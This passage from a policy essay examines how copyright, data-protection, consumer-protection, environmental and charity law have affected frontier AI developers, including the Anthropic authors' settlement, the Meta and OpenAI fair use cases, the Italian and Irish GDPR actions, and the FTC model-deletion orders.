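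The following month Alsup certified a class action, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of nearly everyone in the same position and expanded the claim from a few books to potentially millions. Anthropic argued that the possible damages were too large for a class action. Alsup rejected this argument, reasoning that a defendant should not escape a class action merely because it might owe a great deal, as reported in JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025).

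Anthropic then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification. In its petition the company complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It said it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars. Trade associations warned that the case could ruin the whole American AI industry, according to heise online's *AI industry fears largest ever class action copyright lawsuit in the US*. Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' group that favours fair use, also supported an appeal because it feared that damages on this scale would force a settlement and leave the legal questions about AI without a proper answer.

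These statements came from parties who wanted the court to intervene, so they had reason to exaggerate. They were right about the pressure to settle, which Anthropic agreed to do within weeks, before a trial planned for December. The ruin they predicted did not happen. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval to a payment of $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

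| Rate per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary statutory minimum | $361.5 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

The settlement came to slightly more than $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees were deducted, about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum. The number of books had fallen from 7 million largely because the library contained duplicates and many works without a timely American copyright registration.

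Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a heavier burden in 2025 than it would have been in late 2026. By July 2025 the company had raised about $17.2 billion since its founding, much of it in cloud computing credits. The settlement equalled about 9 percent of that total, and the theoretical maximum award would have been four times the total. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for about $81 billion. The settlement was less than 2 percent of that sum, and even the theoretical maximum would have been smaller than it. A large judgment might therefore have done damage in 2025 that it could not have done sixteen months later. Anthropic could also have appealed, and judges often cut enormous statutory awards.

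More important for the existing-law tactic, the settlement compensated owners for the way Anthropic had acquired their books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may train on a book after buying one copy. Anthropic had begun doing this in 2024, buying print books in bulk, cutting them apart and scanning them. If a book costs $20 to buy and scan, an invented but plausible figure, 7 million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The suit therefore made past training more expensive but removed little of the data available for future training.

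The case took about thirteen months from the complaint to the settlement terms, which was faster than critics of litigation had feared. But it ended quickly because it settled, so no appeals court reviewed whether training was fair use. After the final approval, an Anthropic lawyer said that the fair use ruling "remains the law today" (The Korea Times, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). This overstates the ruling's effect, because one trial judge's opinion doesn't bind another. Some authors and publishers left the class and are pursuing their own suits against Anthropic.

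### Meta's victory and the argument about market harm

Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same San Francisco court disagreed with him. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but his opinion is in some respects more dangerous to developers than Alsup's.

The two judges disagreed about the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that children taught to write at school might grow up to compete with established authors. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person can use a language model to generate countless competing works in very little time. Under this theory, known as market dilution, a model can harm authors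 without reproducing any of their sentences. Chhabria thought the theory would often defeat a fair use defence, but the thirteen authors in his case lost because they hardly argued it and presented no real evidence for it.

*Kadrey* therefore cost Meta legal fees, and Judge Chhabria's opinion showed later plaintiffs how to bring a stronger case. If higher courts accept the market dilution theory, buying one copy of each book will no longer be enough, and developers will need licences for training. Even then, Chhabria did not expect AI development to stop. He reasoned that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay the owners. *Bartz* supports that prediction for developers with a great deal of money.

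### The 10.8 million works asserted against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next important ruling will probably come in the New York Times suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which other news publishers have joined. Together, the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the three rates used for *Bartz*, the total would be $8.1 billion at the minimum, about $33 billion at the settlement rate, or $1.62 trillion at the maximum.

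None of these figures is a forecast. The publishers must first defeat the fair use defence, and two rules could then sharply reduce the number of works that count towards statutory damages. First, American law generally allows these damages only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. Second, the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles, and publishers often register whole issues. If an issue contained 100 articles on average, 10.8 million articles would count as 108,000 works, and minimum damages would fall from $8.1 billion to $81 million.

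On the second point, newspaper publishers can reply that they publish each article on its own web page. The federal appeals court for New York decided in 2010 that an album counts as one work if the owner issued the songs as an album, but in 2016 it upheld separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. Until the court decides whether articles are more like songs on an album or songs sold individually, the damages could be anything from a modest expense to more than any company could pay.

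The litigation has now reached summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. The companies filed their motions in September 2026, and in late October the publishers asked the judge not to find fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The judge had not ruled as of November, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December, nearly three years after the newspaper filed its complaint.

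In early September the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times case, telling the court that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge doesn't have to agree. Ross cited the department's position to the Third Circuit and still lost, though Thomson Reuters had objected that the statement didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The filing matters more as a sign that the government would help developers that lost. Critics of using existing law to slow AI expected companies to seek that help after losing in court, and OpenAI already has the government's support before any loss.

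A partial victory for the publishers might also leave training unaffected. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agreed, OpenAI might have to change that feature of ChatGPT or license the content it uses, while its researchers could go on training new models with the same archive.

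### A European ruling on song lyrics

Ellen's plan relied on European courts, and a German court has since ruled against a frontier developer. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 because ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA only a year later, on 11 November 2025.

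The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that a text stored in a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) counts as a copy under copyright law. The judges reasoned that the EU's text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI because it covers copies made to analyse a text, and a model that stores the text and can reproduce it goes beyond analysis. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, refused it a six-month grace period and held it liable for damages.

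Under this reasoning, if a model contains unlawful copies, blocking the chatbot from printing them may not be enough, and a developer might have to retrain the model or take it off the German market. The actual consequences were small. OpenAI pointed out that the ruling concerned a limited set of lyrics. ChatGPT remained available in Germany, and the judgment was open to appeal. GEMA wanted OpenAI to buy a licence it had already designed for AI companies, and was not trying to have ChatGPT removed. Chhabria's expectation that developers would pay again seems more realistic than a shortage of data.

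### Could developers manage with licensed data?

If courts went further and forbade training on any copyrighted work without permission, developers could lawfully train only on material that is free to use or that they pay for.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code and old books. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

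So a ban on unlicensed text would not have prevented models of that kind. But the smallest versions of Llama 1 and 2 were well behind the frontier even when they were released in 2023. Larger models need more text. Meta used over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, so a developer limited to the Common Pile would have to repeat the same text many times to reach that amount, and a model learns less from each repetition. The experiment suggests that copyright probably could not stop the development of language models altogether, but it does not show how far a frontier model would fall behind without books, journalism and most of the web.

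Paying for all of a model's training data could be extremely expensive. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even assuming very low wages, the estimates were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model. For a model that costs $100 million to train, that is $1 billion to $100 billion. Costs at the upper end would force even the richest developers to change their plans.

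Those figures measure the labour that went into the data, however, not the price an owner would accept. Owners may accept less because the work is already done and a licence usually leaves them free to sell it again. Writers in *Bartz* received about $3,000 per book before fees, far less than the wages for the months it takes to write one. Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that developers owe writers more, but no court has ordered payment on that basis. Copyright would make data scarce only if judges required permission for training and many owners then refused, or asked for much more than they have accepted so far.

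### From legal costs to delay

None of the rulings, company statements or news reports about these cases describes a copyright suit delaying a frontier training run. Anthropic released new Claude models in February, May and August 2025, while the authors' suit was pending. Lawyers may still have kept researchers away from certain datasets, and Anthropic could otherwise have spent the $1.5 billion settlement on chips or staff, but nobody has publicly shown that such losses delayed a release.

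Even a lawsuit that visibly delayed one developer might do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not promised to wait. If the same ratio held for longer delays, a lawsuit would have to delay one leading developer's training by 14 to 21 months to postpone those capabilities by a month. A precedent that bound every American developer at once could postpone them considerably more. The New York Times litigation is the closest to producing one, though the ruling would first have to survive an appeal.

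## What privacy and other laws have stopped or delayed

Data protection law has caused measurable delays for AI developers. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and Meta waited about a year before training its models on European users' posts. Both companies then went ahead with most of what they had planned.

### How a GDPR claim against a model works

Training data is full of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. A case can begin with a complaint to a national regulator, the regulator's own investigation or a lawsuit. If a company has its European base in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads. For most large American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

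The developer must first name a legal basis for using the data. Consent is rarely practical for text scraped from the web, because nobody can ask everyone whose name appears in it, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in December 2024 how this applies to AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer must meet three conditions:

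- the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, such as building a chatbot to assist users;
- the developer needs the personal data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it;
- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third condition depends partly on what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data. A developer can improve its position by skipping websites that refuse scraping, replacing real names with invented ones, or waiting between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can object. The board does not say how long that delay should be.

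Even a developer with a valid legitimate interest must respect people's right to object. People can also demand that a company erase data it has processed unlawfully. A developer can remove someone from a dataset fairly easily before training, but removing them from a trained model is much harder because its parameters contain no separate file on each person. Developers can instead add filters that stop a chatbot from printing the information, which costs far less than retraining.

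If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB says they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether it is technically and financially feasible and whether retraining would solve the problem. They may well therefore hesitate to order the erasure of a model that cost hundreds of millions to train.

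The board also regards a model as anonymous if the chance of getting anybody's personal data out of it is insignificant. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, and unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful, though regulators can still penalise the training.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the bug prompted the investigation, but the authority also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages. The order took effect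 as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The condition on legal basis was mild. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) explains that OpenAI could no longer justify training on users' data by its contract with them and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It also published a notice about training, gave Europeans a form for objecting or requesting deletion, let users keep their conversations out of training and began asking for their age. It could not yet correct false statements about people and said it was still researching the problem.

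The order only delayed the use of a finished product in Italy, where ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Fortune (2023) reported that the Garante had said it didn't want to hamper AI's development, and none of its conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain a model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and the Garante's long account of the case mentions no interruption in training.

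The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to identify a legal basis before it began training. The fine was equivalent to $15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, or about 1 percent of what Anthropic later agreed to pay authors. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

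The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised as the company's European base from 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have handed the pending case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Because this settled the appeal, the judge never considered whether the training had been lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that European enforcement has produced only one fine, which did not survive.

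Companies outside Europe can be even harder for European regulators to control. In early 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had been downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek kept releasing new models that year.

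### Meta's postponed training

The Irish regulator obtained a longer delay from Meta without a formal order. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The DPC raised concerns, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. In June Meta agreed to wait, and the DPC (2024) welcomed the decision.

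Meta also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. The company said that without local information it could only offer Europeans "a second-rate experience" (quoted in Baker, 2024, *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*). Meta had an interest in blaming the regulator for a worse product, and it launched a limited version in Europe in March 2025, before it had trained on the posts.

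Much of the year went on finding out what the law required. The DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion in September 2024, received it in December and then reviewed a revised plan from Meta. The DPC (2025) lists what Meta changed:

- clearer notices, and more time for users to respond to them;
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and stayed open for over a year;
- measures to remove identifying details from the data and to filter what the model produces;
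- new assessments of the risks and of Meta's legitimate interest.

A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that no milder method would work equally well, and that nobody could reliably anonymise so much data. It also gave weight to users having known about the plan since the previous year and being able to object, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The ruling was final only for the urgent proceedings, so the association could still bring a full case. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that welcomed the ruling, notes that Meta began training four days after it, about a year later than first planned.

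Meta kept training on other data during that year. It released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, and the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. The pause deprived Meta of one source of text, most useful for European languages and local knowledge, but doesn't seem to have delayed its main models. The regulator and the consumer association were trying to protect users' control over their posts, and neither asked Meta to build less capable AI.

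The pause supports one claim made by the tactic's advocates, that a regulator can act quickly. The DPC obtained it within three months of learning about the plan, while the New York Times has waited nearly three years for a ruling on fair use. But the DPC got its result by negotiating improvements, and once Meta had made them, the DPC had little reason to prolong the delay.

### The Digital Omnibus

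European governments now want to settle the dispute over legal basis in the developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part postponing deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would add an article to the GDPR stating that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Developers often rely on this basis already, but lawyers dispute whether they may, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, however, according to White's *EU member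 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so a company could not escape the law through a narrower one.

Privacy campaigners strongly oppose the change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the governments' position to cause controversy. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and the three institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

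As in the New York Times case, governments are taking the developers' side before developers have decisively lost in court. If the article becomes law, it will be much harder to claim that a developer had no possible legal basis for training. Claims about objections, excessive data or poor safeguards would probably still be possible, but these lead to better forms and filters more often than to a halt.

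### Model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has used that law to make companies destroy models.

For example, in 2021 the FTC brought a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on. For most users it was on by default, and they could not turn it off until 2019. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It extracted millions of faces from users' photos and used them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses.

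The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of former users, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. The company paid no fine. The reasoning behind such orders is that a company still profits from the deception if it deletes the data but keeps the model.

Everalbum stayed in the face recognition business after the order. It had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest model used no data from Ever's users. A developer with other data can replace a deleted model by paying to train a new one. For a frontier model that would be very expensive, and the developer would have no product to sell in the meantime. But no FTC deletion order has applied to a frontier model. Everalbum had broken specific promises to its own customers, and it agreed to the deletion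 in a settlement. A developer that scraped public websites made no such promises to the people who wrote those sites, and a large company would probably fight the order in court.

### The complaint against GPT-4

A complaint to the FTC in March 2023 came closest of all these cases to openly using existing law to slow frontier AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed it on 30 March, the same day as the Italian order. The group described GPT-4 as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, relying heavily on dangers that OpenAI itself had described when it released the model. It argued that selling such a product was an unfair and deceptive practice, and asked the FTC to investigate, halt further commercial releases of GPT models and require independent assessments.

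The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had just signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The ban on commercial releases that the group requested in its complaint was narrower than that pause, because OpenAI could have continued training. The group also argued more about consumer protection than extinction. But it said openly that it wanted the releases to stop, which answers critics' charge that the tactic is dishonest.

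In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including some on false statements about real people and on the March bug that had prompted the Italian investigation. The FTC did not order a halt. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-5 in August 2025.

The federal government has since become less receptive to such complaints. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

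### Gas turbines in Memphis and OpenAI's charity

Environmental law, which Ellen hoped to use against data centres, has been tested in Memphis. Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre there in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, counted as many as 35 turbines and threatened to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and the NAACP and a local group appealed. A week after the permit was granted, xAI released Grok 4, which it had trained at the site. In February 2026 the NAACP threatened another suit, over turbines at a second xAI site just across the state line in Mississippi. The challengers wanted cleaner air for nearby neighbourhoods, which are mostly Black and already heavily polluted. They were not trying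 to slow AI, and the dispute did not visibly slow it.

OpenAI began as a charity and later wanted to free its commercial arm from the charity's control. Musk, a co-founder, sued in 2024, arguing that this broke the promises on which he had donated. He had signed the 2023 pause letter, but he was also building a competitor to OpenAI. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, supported his request for an injunction because it wanted a charity with a duty to the public to stay in charge. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block the conversion while the case continued. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had more influence. OpenAI's investors could have withheld up to $20 billion, over thirteen times the Anthropic settlement, if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed a revised plan that October, after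 the two officials had obtained concessions. The charity kept the power to appoint the company's board, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model, a power the FTC had declined to use. The agreement leaves OpenAI free to train new models. Musk's suit continued after the restructuring.
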